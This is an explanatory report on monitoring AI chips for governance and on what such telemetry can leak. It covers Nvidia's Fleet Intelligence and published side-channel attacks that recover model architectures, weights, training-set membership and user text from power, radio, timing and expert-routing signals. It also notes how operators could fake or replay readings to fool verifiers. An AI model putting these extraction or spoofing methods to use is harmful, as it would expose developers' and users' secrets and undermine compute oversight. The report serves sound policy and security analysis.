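# Monitoring AI chips without revealing the models, data and software that run on them

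## What hardware monitoring measures and what customers want kept secret

Hardware monitoring means measuring what AI chips do, such as how much power they draw and how much memory they use, to learn what their users are doing with them. Cloud companies already take such measurements to bill customers and find broken machines. Researchers and some governments would also like to use them to check whether AI rules are being followed, for example by determining whether a cluster of chips is training a large new model or only running an existing one.

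Measurements that show whether a customer is running a large training run can also reveal other things about its work. A company renting ten thousand chips might be willing to prove that it has no such run under way, but still refuse to let the chips' owner, the chip maker or a foreign government find out how it builds its models. How far it can prove this while keeping its methods secret depends on what the instruments measure and who sees the results.

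### The chips and their work

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built for drawing images that perform the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, typically one multiplication or addition, and regulators use the total number of FLOPs to measure the size of a training run. The GPU runs a model as a sequence of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as one matrix multiplication. The order and length of the kernels follow from the model's structure.

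Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it behaves. In each step, the model makes a prediction in a forward pass, the software calculates how each weight contributed to the error in a backward pass, and an optimizer adjusts the weights. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so the amount and timing of the physical work a chip does in training differ from those in inference.

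### What the instruments read

A workload is any program that a customer runs on the hardware, and telemetry is the measurements collected while it runs. On Nvidia's GPUs the easiest source is NVML, the company's standard software interface for slow, coarse readings. Rahman and Tajdari record nine of these readings once a second: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer.

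Performance counters, which are registers on the chip that count events such as instructions executed or bytes loaded, give finer-grained measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres, already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips.

An observer can also monitor a chip without using its own instruments, through a side channel, which is a physical or timing effect of a computation that unintentionally reveals information. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives execution time, power variation and electromagnetic emanations as examples. The term usually appears in research on attacks, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, use side channels for inspection,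 with a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables.

Proposals for making such readings trustworthy, or keeping them private, use tools from computer security. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose code and data even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change, although Monfared and colleagues list many successful attacks on commercial ones. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the chip and the software it is running. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. An owner who publishes the fingerprint has made a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the file private but lets others detect whether the owner later swaps it. Careful designers add a secret random number before hashing, because an outsider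 who suspects what the file contains could otherwise hash the guess and compare the fingerprints.

### Who wants the readings

Cloud providers monitor their machines to bill customers by the second or the hour, and they track power, temperature and network status to keep their clusters healthy (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). Chip makers also have a commercial interest in monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of some customers who bought Nvidia's gaming GPUs in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service.

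Governments are interested in monitoring AI chips for two reasons. The first is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and wants to know whether chips sold to other countries have stayed in those countries. The second is to enforce rules that apply to training runs above a certain size. In October 2023 the US government ordered developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, which would occupy tens of thousands of H100s for about three months. It rescinded the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Both rules relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that neither jurisdiction set up an independent technical way to check them.

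International agreements are the most demanding use of hardware monitoring. Rival states might accept limits on AI only if each can check the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out what this would require for anyone using thousands of AI chips for several months. An inspector would have to confirm that the operator has described its declared uses accurately and has no undeclared ones.

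These purposes require very different amounts of information. Billing requires hours and machine types. Checking export compliance requires a location, and checking a threshold requires a rough count of operations. Enforcing a treaty that required safety tests on every powerful model would require evidence of which model, data and code ran, which is nearly the same information that developers most want to hide.

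### What customers want to hide

Monfared and colleagues name three things that monitoring must not leak: model architectures, training data and application logic.

The architecture is the model's design: how many layers it has, how wide they are, and what numerical precision it uses. Developers find a good design through many expensive experiments, and a competitor who learns the result can skip them. O'Gara and colleagues describe a harm to the public as well as to the developer. If monitoring leaks breakthroughs, rivals speed up, and even the fear of leaks may push developers to hurry.

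Training data costs money to collect, clean and license, and the mixture of sources is itself a trade secret. Some of the data, such as medical records, may also belong to people to whom the developer owes confidentiality.

Application logic means what the program does and for whom. A hedge fund might use an ordinary model on public data and still want to hide that it is forecasting wheat prices. An army can need to hide that a project exists at all, and O'Gara and colleagues single out government and military work as especially sensitive. Application logic also takes less information to reveal than the other secrets do. Sometimes a process name is enough, and according to NVIDIA, NVML reports the name and memory use of each active process on a GPU.

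Weights and user prompts need separate treatment. A thief who has only the architecture must still pay to train the model, while one who also has the weights has the finished product. The size of the weights gives them some protection. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes. Nine NVML readings a second, at a generous four bytes each, come to 36 bytes a second, so a log from one GPU would need more than 120 years to carry that much even if every bit in it concerned the weights. A description of the architecture could fit in a few hundred bytes. Size protects the weights less against faster side channels.

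Prompts, the text that people type into a model, exist only once a model is in use, and they belong to users who have no say in any monitoring arrangement. Heim and colleagues note that Europe's data protection rules place fewer limits on information about companies than on individuals' personal data, so a scheme that lawfully monitors a developer's training runs might be unlawful if it exposed the conversations of that developer's customers.

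### Who might be looking

The observer closest to a customer's workload is another customer on the same server. Cloud providers divide servers among customers with virtualization, software that makes one machine look like several, and Monfared and colleagues warn that this sharing creates side channels and timing leaks. The largest AI jobs usually have their machines to themselves, so this risk mainly affects smaller customers.

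The cloud provider controls the building, the network and often the software layer beneath the customer's programs. The chip maker writes the drivers and firmware through which the readings pass, and may receive some of them. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the machine details and recurring telemetry that its Fleet Intelligence software gathers from enrolled machines. A government may see readings as a regulator. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for agencies to listen to voice calls. Objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use, and O'Gara and colleagues expect anything resembling it to meet similar suspicion. A rival state may see readings through inspections allowed by a treaty, through spying, or both.

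Readings can also pass from one of these parties to another. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to assist the state, and to US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. Even a customer that fully trusts its cloud provider therefore has to consider who could force the provider to share readings or break into its systems.

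The customer and the operator (the party that owns or runs the hardware) are sometimes the same company, as when a large AI developer trains in its own data centre. No separate operator then sits between the developer and the verifier, the party that reads the measurements to check a claim or compliance with a rule. This arrangement reduces the developer's risk from other customers. It also makes the developer a greater threat to the verifier, because the developer controls all the software on the machine.

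### What a cloud provider already sees

Customers who rent their chips have already given up some of this information. Heim and colleagues determined how much by reading published privacy policies and conducting six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Kind of information | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes |
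| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes |
| Individual server | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some did |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

Even billing information reveals something about a customer's plans. A customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network is probably planning a large training run, and the provider can infer this before any computation starts. Cluster readings then help to show whether the run took place. With "bare metal" rental, where the customer manages all the software on the server, the provider can still monitor the network but can't see most of what happens inside the machine.

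The line between harmless and harmful readings falls somewhere in the fourth row. Heim and colleagues classed server-level readings as usable for oversight, but noted in a footnote that collecting and analysing certain metadata could expose details of a customer's data. They were more hesitant about performance counters that separate operations by numerical precision, and called that much telemetry on an individual customer unusual.

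The tools for hardware monitoring are now a standard product. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation recommends its low-overhead hardware counters for continuous telemetry across a cluster, and NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists separate readings for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Numerical precision is part of a model's design, so these counters directly reveal a small part of its architecture. The equipment now allows a provider to record these readings for each customer, so whether it does depends on policy and contract.

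Providers do exclude customers' content from their monitoring. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers that it has no visibility into the type of data they run. That statement covers only what the company reads, so someone might still be able to work out information from the machines' power use, traffic and timing.

### Content-agnostic and leak-free

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine NVML readings as "content-agnostic and privacy-preserving" because the readings involve no access to weights, training data or training settings. The readings are content-agnostic, but that does not by itself make them privacy-preserving.

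Telemetry is content-agnostic if it never reads weights, data or code. This depends on where the instrument is connected, and anyone can confirm it from the list of readings. Telemetry is leak-free only if an observer who has it can tell no more about the customer's secrets than an observer who does not. The list of readings cannot establish this, because it depends on everything that anyone might infer from them. Useful telemetry cannot be leak-free in every respect, because a monitor works only if its readings depend on the workload. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, use theirs to infer whether a customer is training a model. A customer can reasonably ask that the readings depend on the permitted fact and on as little else as possible.

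Ordinary readings probably depend on more than that. Heim and colleagues warn providers that the signatures of AI workloads vary with the model's architecture and training algorithm, so classifiers will need regular updating. They raise this as a maintenance problem, but it also means that a signature carries information about the architecture. Memory use can also indicate a model's size, since at 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs 140. This isn't always reliable, because some software reserves nearly all the memory in advance whatever it is running. In studies cited by Gargiulo and Kulp, attackers went further and used side channels to recover network architectures and weights, and to reconstruct users' text.

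Processing a measurement can remove information about the workload but never add any, a rule known in information theory as the data processing inequality. Software can narrow a power reading towards the permitted fact by averaging it over a minute, rounding it off, or reducing it to the single word "training". Each of these steps discards detail that no later analysis of the result can restore. In symbols, if *W* is the workload, *M* the raw reading and *R* a result computed from *M* alone, then *I(W;R)* ≤ *I(W;M)*, where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another.

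Whoever holds the raw reading holds all the information that could ever be extracted from it, including by methods not yet invented. A log kept for five years can be analyzed with any method developed in that time. An observer who can compare a new trace with measurements of many known models will learn more from it than a beginner would, though never more than the trace contains. A second instrument adds a new measurement, and the two together may reveal information that neither reveals alone.

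Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a developer's activity if the monitor reports often. Each answer carries at most one bit, but a monitor that reports every five seconds gives 17,280 answers a day, enough to show when the developer started a run, when the run crashed and how long the repair took.

Who has to trust whom therefore depends on where the readings are processed. If the verifier takes the raw readings and reduces them, the customer must trust the verifier with all the detail. If the operator reduces them first, the verifier doesn't see the detail but must trust the result. Gargiulo and Kulp stress that on-chip readings pass through software under the operator's control, which could invent values or replay old ones from an approved job. Processing the readings in protected hardware is a middle option, but it requires trusting whoever designed and built that hardware.

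A monitoring system can be judged, then, by asking four things about it:

1. What does it measure, how often and how finely?
2. What question does the measurement answer, and how reliably, if the operator is trying to cheat?
3. What else could someone infer from the same readings about the architecture, the data, the application, the weights or the users?
4. Whom must each side trust: the customer to keep its secrets, and the verifier to get a true reading?

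## How hardware measurements have exposed models, training data and user text

Since 2018, security researchers have measured power, timing, radiation or event counts on chips running neural networks, and tried to reconstruct information that the networks' owners would want to hide. They have recovered architectures many times, in one case from power and temperature readings alone, and have reconstructed users' text from one popular type of language model. Attacks on weights and training data have worked only under much narrower conditions.

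In most of the attacks, the researchers first run known networks on a chip they control, record the signals, and train a classifier to recover the information they want from those signals. Then they give the classifier signals from the victim. How well this works depends partly on how closely the training conditions resembled the victim's.

### Architecture

Each type of layer in a neural network has its own pattern of computation and memory access, and the time a layer takes to run depends on its size. The GPU's memory traffic and power use therefore rise and fall as it moves from one layer to the next.

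In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues ran a spy program on the same GPU as the victim's network to read the GPU's performance counters. They used a classifier to infer parts of the network's structure from the readings, such as the number of neurons in a layer. According to UC Riverside (2018), Nvidia responded by planning to let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. *Leaky DNN* (Wei and colleagues, 2020) used a side channel that arises when a GPU switches between programs. *DeepSniffer* used the volume of memory reads and writes in each kernel, along with the usual order of layers in network designs.

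Maia and colleagues, in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), recovered details of neural networks using a cheap magnetic sensor fixed to the GPU's power cable. A careful operator can often keep a spy program off the machine, but this method does not need one. One neural network identified the target's layers from the signal, and others estimated each layer's settings. An optimization step then adjusted the estimates until neighbouring layers fitted together. The method worked on networks as large as ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers.

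In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) took measurements from across the room instead of from inside the machine. A GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves, whose strength varies with memory traffic. The team picked them up at around 5 GHz with an antenna and receiver small enough to hide in a backpack. They tested the attack on five Nvidia gaming GPUs and 260 model architectures that their classifier had never seen, including random designs and variants of well-known image and language models.

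The classifier named the correct layer type for 97.6% of the moments in a recording and estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings correctly. Recordings averaged 0.12 seconds. The researchers then built four of the reconstructed networks and trained them on the original task. The four networks came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

Those figures come from an antenna one metre away. In a separate test on one GPU, layer accuracy was still above 86% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. Walls of wood, glass or concrete made little difference. Changing the chip had a larger effect. When the classifier was trained on one generation of GPUs and tested on another, layer accuracy averaged 70.5%. Deep networks were also harder to reconstruct exactly. For ResNet-101, correcting the reconstruction would have meant inserting, deleting or replacing about a fifth as many layers as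 the network has.

The work won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a leading security conference, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*. It does not yet show a working attack on a large AI developer, because each victim network ran on a single gaming card, while a large language model may be spread over many data-centre GPUs that all radiate at once. Xiao and colleagues recorded emissions from a GPU running Llama, Meta's family of language models, and expect their method to extend to large language models. They suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs' signals, but leave that to future work.

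A GPU's power and temperature can reveal something about the architecture of the model running on it, and an ordinary user of the machine can read both without special privileges. *Energon* (2025) used only these readings to attack publicly available transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformers included both language and image models. The attack identified the model's family with an average accuracy above 89%. It also classified settings such as the number of layers and attention heads (parallel units that relate the parts of an input to one another) with 100% accuracy, even when other programs were running on the GPU. Because the models were public, the result is strong evidence that coarse readings can distinguish known designs, but weaker evidence that they would reveal a secret and original one.

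### Weights

The best-developed method for recovering individual weights comes from attacks on encryption chips. The attacker feeds the network known inputs, guesses the value of one weight, and calculates which bits in the chip's registers would change during the multiplication, and so roughly how much energy the chip would use. Over many recordings, predictions from the correct guess match the measured signal more closely than predictions from wrong guesses.

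*BarraCUDA* (2023) extracted model weights from hardware measurements of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and other devices. Once the measurements were aligned, extracting a 16-bit weight took six minutes. At that rate, one machine would take about 800,000 years to extract a model with 70 billion weights. An attacker could split the work among many machines but would still have to pay for all the computing.

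Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the method more efficient in *Kraken*. A GPU runs its threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32, and many threads in a group use the same weight at the same time. *BarraCUDA* modelled the energy use of a single thread, while Horvath and colleagues added up the energy use of all the threads in a group that shared a weight, which gave a clearer signal. They also attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia's chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network, using 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight on average, where *BarraCUDA* had needed millions.

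The conditions of this experiment favored the attacker. The probe sat directly over the bare silicon of a Jetson board and took 20 billion samples a second. The researchers chose the inputs and set most of them to zero to isolate one weight at a time. They note that this method doesn't work on language models, which convert each token (a word or piece of a word) into a fixed list of numbers before the arithmetic begins.

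The researchers also tried to recover weights from a distance, using an antenna placed behind glass one metre from a gaming GPU that was running a version of Llama with about a billion weights. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights in each of three matrices and had to choose the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. Information about the weights clearly reached the antenna, but the researchers call the attack "not yet practical", and metal shielding would stop it.

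Many companies adapt an open model with a method called LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of additional weights. Anyone can download the open model, so an attacker would need to steal only the additional weights. Developers who train their own models from scratch are much better protected.

The same antenna picked up usage details far more easily than weights. Each token the model generated appeared as a separate burst in the signal, so an observer could count the tokens in an answer. Larger batches, in which the GPU processes more inputs together, took visibly longer.

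### User text and the choice of experts

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same sequence of operations, regardless of the token's meaning. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts. Parts of the network are divided into smaller blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Skipping the other experts saves most of the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token.

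The router works from *u*, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network. It gives every expert a score based on *u* and selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

*h* = *u* + Σ *g*ᵢ *e*ᵢ(*u*),

where the sum runs over the selected experts, *e*ᵢ(*u*) is the result from expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is a weighting based on its score. The model calculates *u* from the token and the words before it, so the choice of experts depends on the text. Anyone who can see which experts are working therefore learns something about what the user wrote.

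In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how strong this dependence is. They gave DeepSeek-V2 Lite prompts about different illnesses and counted the tokens that reached each of its 1,664 experts. The loads of 353 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, compared with only 85 between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer. Similar subjects thus produce similar patterns, as one would expect if experts specialize by content.

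An observer of the hardware learns less about a prompt than about the answer. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the observer can see only how many tokens went to each expert. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so the observer can see which experts each token activates.

Ding and colleagues used Nsight, Nvidia's tool for analysing GPU program performance, to read prompts. Each expert ran a certain kernel exactly once, and the number of threads in that kernel matched the number of tokens the expert had received. The attack ran on the same workstation GPU as the model and did not need administrator rights. When prompts followed a known template, like a standard medical form, the attack identified the illness from 116 possibilities in 99.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

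For short free-text prompts to the same model, accuracy fell to 56.5%, even though the researchers logged the expert loads in software and so avoided hardware measurement error. Accuracy also depended on the model's design. In long free-text prompts, the expert loads revealed the illness 94.5% of the time for Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 experts per layer, but 8.2% of the time for a small model with four experts per layer.

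To recover the model's answers, the team timed the GPU's access to different regions of memory, which revealed which experts the model had just used. The attack recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the answers, and a similar attack on a model running on an ordinary processor recovered 92.8%. Many of the errors preserved the meaning, such as "home" for "house". Accuracy depended on the text used to train the attack. With expert choices logged in software, the attack recovered 91.5% of tokens in medical answers after training on medical text, but 76.0% after training on financial text.

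These attacks targeted one user's request at a time. A busy commercial service combines requests from many users in a batch, which adds their expert loads together. That should make one person's illness much harder to identify, although it would not hide a subject that most of the users had in common.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much text an observer could recover if they already had a complete record of a model's expert choices. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that selects four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. After training on 100 million tokens of web text, their decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens in unseen 32-token passages.

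A rough calculation shows why so much is recoverable. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15 bits, and 24 layers can carry up to 363. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most about 18 bits. Most of the 363 bits are not information about the token itself, because the layers' choices overlap heavily and also depend on the surrounding words, but the record still has more than enough capacity to identify the token.

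The experiment also shows how better methods can recover more text from old logs. A simple decoder that looked at each token separately recovered 63.1% of tokens from the expert choices. The better decoder recovered 91.2% from the same kind of record by looking at the whole passage together.

Getting a complete record of expert choices is the difficult part. Nuriyev and Kulp did not extract one from hardware, and they did not test records with missing layers or decoding across different model families. When they replaced some of the expert choices with random ones, the decoder became less accurate but still recovered some of the text. They point out that the experts in a large model are often spread across different GPUs. An observer might then need to see only which GPU was active at each moment. Activity per GPU is a standard reading, but at one reading a second, each value would combine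 the work of many tokens.

Researchers are now extending such attacks from models to the agents built on them. *PolicySniff* (2026) infers the state of an agent's policy from the agent's use of a shared GPU. That state is closer to what this report calls application logic.

### Training data

Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular item, such as one patient's record, was in a model's training set. The attacker must already have the item and learns only a yes or no, but that can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, a "yes" reveals that the patient has the disease. A copyright owner might use the same technique to find out whether a company had trained a model on the owner's work without permission.

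Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Most attacks measure this confidence from the model's outputs, and companies can defend against them by hiding the confidence scores. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure confidence from hardware.

AMX is a unit for matrix multiplication in Intel's recent server processors. To save power, the processor switches the unit off in stages when it is idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 after a long idle period. A program can therefore time its own multiplication to detect whether another program on the same processor core has used the unit recently.

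The attack targeted a small 24-layer transformer with an "early exit", which let it stop after the twelfth layer if it was already confident of its answer. The model stopped early more often on items from its training set, so the AMX unit tended to go idle sooner on those items. The attacker used this timing to classify items as training data or not, and was right for 81% of them. The attack flagged 78% of the training items and wrongly flagged 16% of the others.

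That error rate matters when few of the tested records were in the training set. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 records, of which ten were used in training. The attack would flag about eight of those ten, along with about 158 that were not used. A flag would therefore raise the probability that a record was in the training set from 1% to only about 5%.

The attack also needs a model whose amount of work depends on its confidence. The researchers list several published designs that work this way, but a model that always runs all of its layers would not give the same signal. The attacker has to run the item through the finished model while timing the processor, so a power log from the original training run is not enough on its own. The attack does not recover the training data itself, or the mixture of sources that a developer might regard as a trade secret.

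The timing differences remained visible when AMX ran inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, because a program inside SGX still shares the AMX unit's power state with other programs on the same core. This is the vulnerability's most worrying feature for hardware monitoring. Kalyanapu and colleagues reported it to Intel, and in June 2024 the computer maker Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. Resetting the unit whenever the processor switches programs would increase power consumption by 2% to 12%.

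### What decides how much leaks

Xiao and colleagues reduced their signal to 10,000 samples a second before analysing it, which left about 1,200 samples for an average recording. About eight such recordings would fit between two NVML readings taken a second apart, so those readings would miss all of that detail. Slow readings therefore protect a network's layer-by-layer structure, but they don't prevent an observer from recognizing a known model, because average power and memory traffic also differ between models. *EZClone* (2023) predicted architectures from overall GPU profiles without a time series.

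Most of these studies observed finished models answering inputs, while governance monitoring mainly targets training. Training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, which should help an observer average out noise and recover the architecture. The weights should be harder to recover because they change at every step.

The attack on medical prompts depended on separate readings for each kernel, because a total for the whole GPU mixes every layer and expert together. Nsight also labels each kernel with the process that launched it, so the attacker could distinguish the target's kernels from other customers' work on the same GPU. Naghibijouybari and colleagues recommended limiting how often programs may request readings and how much detail they receive.

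Every radio signal in these studies weakened with distance, and recovering a full layer of weights required a probe touching or nearly touching the chip. An outside thief would struggle to get that close, but a cloud provider controls the building, and an inspector may have permission to attach instruments. Distance therefore protects a customer least from the parties that would run a monitoring system.

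**Prior knowledge.** *Energon* identified publicly available models, Ding and colleagues practised their attack on the victim model itself, and Nuriyev and Kulp assumed access to a model of the same family. A developer with an unusual, unpublished design is safer from these methods. The likely monitors also have an advantage over ordinary thieves here, because a chip maker or cloud provider can run every open model on the same hardware the developer uses and build a large library of signals for comparison.

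### Which of these signals a monitor would collect

The most alarming results mostly came from signals that no proposed monitoring system needs. The attacks on architecture came much closer to ordinary monitoring.

| Study | Signal | What it exposed | Would a governance monitor collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Energon* | GPU power and temperature | Model family, layers, attention heads | Yes, NVML reports both |
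| *EZClone* | Overall GPU profile | Architecture | Possibly, if it records counter totals |
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | Traces of performance counters | Parts of the architecture | Possibly, if it reads counters often |
| *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* | Magnetic field at the power cable | Architecture | Yes, if an inspector attaches a probe |
| Ding and colleagues | Thread counts for each kernel | Subject of a prompt | Only if it profiles customers' programs |
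| Xiao and colleagues | Radio waves at a distance | Architecture | No |
| Horvath and colleagues | Radiation at the chip's surface | Weights of one small layer | No |
| Kalyanapu and colleagues | Timing on a shared processor core | Training-set membership | No |

A monitor that records only NVML readings is unlikely to expose weights, prompts or training data by any of these methods. But it may well reveal which known family a customer's model belongs to, which a company might want to hide if it has quietly built its product on a competitor's open model.

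Inspectors who measure power from outside the machine would collect much richer signals. Gargiulo and Kulp's proposed inspection probe goes around the GPU's power cable, where Maia and colleagues put their sensor to steal model architectures. Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings contain 10 million samples a second, a thousand times the rate that Xiao and colleagues' classifier used. The two rates are for different kinds of signal, so the probe would not necessarily reveal a thousand times as much. But a customer who agrees to such an inspection has good reason to ask who will hold the raw recordings, and for how long.

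## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the US rules on tracking chips

Nvidia already collects many of these readings from its customers' machines through its Fleet Intelligence service, which began as an optional maintenance tool. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy Nvidia's GPUs and rent them out. The requirement is meant to let US officials check which chips are in which country, but the software can also report how hard each chip is working and on what kind of arithmetic, minute by minute.

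### What the software collects

The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. It sends readings from the GPUs, processors and network links to a portal that Nvidia hosts. In its launch post of May 2026, Nvidia promised that the agent is read-only, so it does not change the machine's settings, and that it "only collects machine telemetry and state data". The agent's source code is public. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, a customer can also have the agent write its readings to a local file to see what it gathers.

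NVIDIA lists every item it collects and gives a reason for each. About 45 items describe the machine, including each GPU's serial number, the firmware version, the server's name, and its public and private IP addresses. More than 50 others are recurring readings of power, temperature, memory in use, hardware faults, traffic between chips, and the share of time each type of arithmetic unit was active.

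By default, the agent takes and sends readings once a minute, updates the inventory once an hour and runs an attestation check once a day, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The operator can set the sending interval anywhere from one second to 24 hours. Nvidia's servers keep the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Settings*. At one reading a minute, a year's log for a single GPU contains 525,600 values of each recurring reading, almost 29 million values in total.

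For the attestation check, the GPU measures its own configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations. The agent also runs on older chips such as the H100, but there Nvidia relies on the serial number that software on the operator's machine reports. That number can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the software. The release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* record a bug, since fixed, that gave some GPUs in the inventory duplicate serial numbers.

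The customer's staff can read the data in the portal, and Nvidia stores it on its own servers. Nvidia also collects what it calls anonymous signals about faults from all its customers to build models that predict failures. A customer can give its cloud provider or another organisation access to its data, according to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*.

For audits, the customer can download an inventory report that Nvidia has signed. According to NVIDIA's *Reports*, anyone can verify that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the agent received true information. The report also records when each server joined and left the service, according to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*. An operator can disconnect a server with one command, but an auditor could see the gap and ask about it.

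### How the list compares with the promise

Taken literally, the promise holds. Nothing on the list contains weights, code, training data or prompts, so the telemetry is content-agnostic.

Fleet Intelligence can still leak information about the workload. All nine of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari use to recognize training have counterparts on the list, so a classifier like theirs could run on Fleet Intelligence data if the agent sampled often enough. The list also includes power and temperature, the two readings that *Energon* used to identify model families. Nvidia's own explanations show that several of the other readings describe the workload.

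| Reading | Nvidia's reason for collecting it | What else it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of 16-bit tensor units | Analysing training and inference performance | The numerical precision of a model |
| Activity of integer tensor units | Tuning inference on quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory | That the customer is running a compressed model |
| Memory in use | Warning that larger batches may not fit | A rough upper limit on the model's size |
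| Traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs | Finding imbalances between GPUs | How the customer has divided a model among its chips |
| Total energy used | Energy accounting, including which tenants use the most | When a run started, crashed and resumed |
| Video decoder activity | Finding bottlenecks in video work | That the application processes video |

The tensor readings also permit an estimate of how large a training run is. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them keep their tensor units active 40% of the time for 60 days, they perform at most

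10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations,

which is twice the EU's threshold for extra duties. The true figure would be lower, because an active unit may not be running at full speed. Still, someone with access to a whole cluster's log could make a fair guess at the total without asking the developer.

At one reading a minute, the log can't show a network's layers one by one. But the energy reading is a running total, so it includes even brief peaks in power between readings. If it rises by 36,000 joules in 60 seconds, the chip drew an average of 600 watts.

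Customers can reduce what they send. One setting turns off the profiling counters, which include the tensor readings, and Nvidia's published example configuration uses it. Another stops the agent from sending any recurring metrics, but the agent still sends a description of the machine. The software can therefore already report which chips a company has without reporting what they are doing. How much Nvidia learns about neoclouds' customers will depend largely on whether neoclouds may use these settings under the new requirement.

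Operators also need to be careful when naming their machines. If the hedge fund from the earlier example named a server "wheat-forecast-01", the agent would send that name along with the serial numbers.

### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia called the service opt-in when it previewed it in December 2025, and described the telemetry as "customer managed and customizable". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports, citing Bloomberg, that by early November 2026 cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the US.

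NVIDIA says the purpose is to let customers verify "the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The company will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the chips are still there. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date for the new requirement.

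Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small part of the total, since Nvidia's cloud service alone uses hundreds of thousands.

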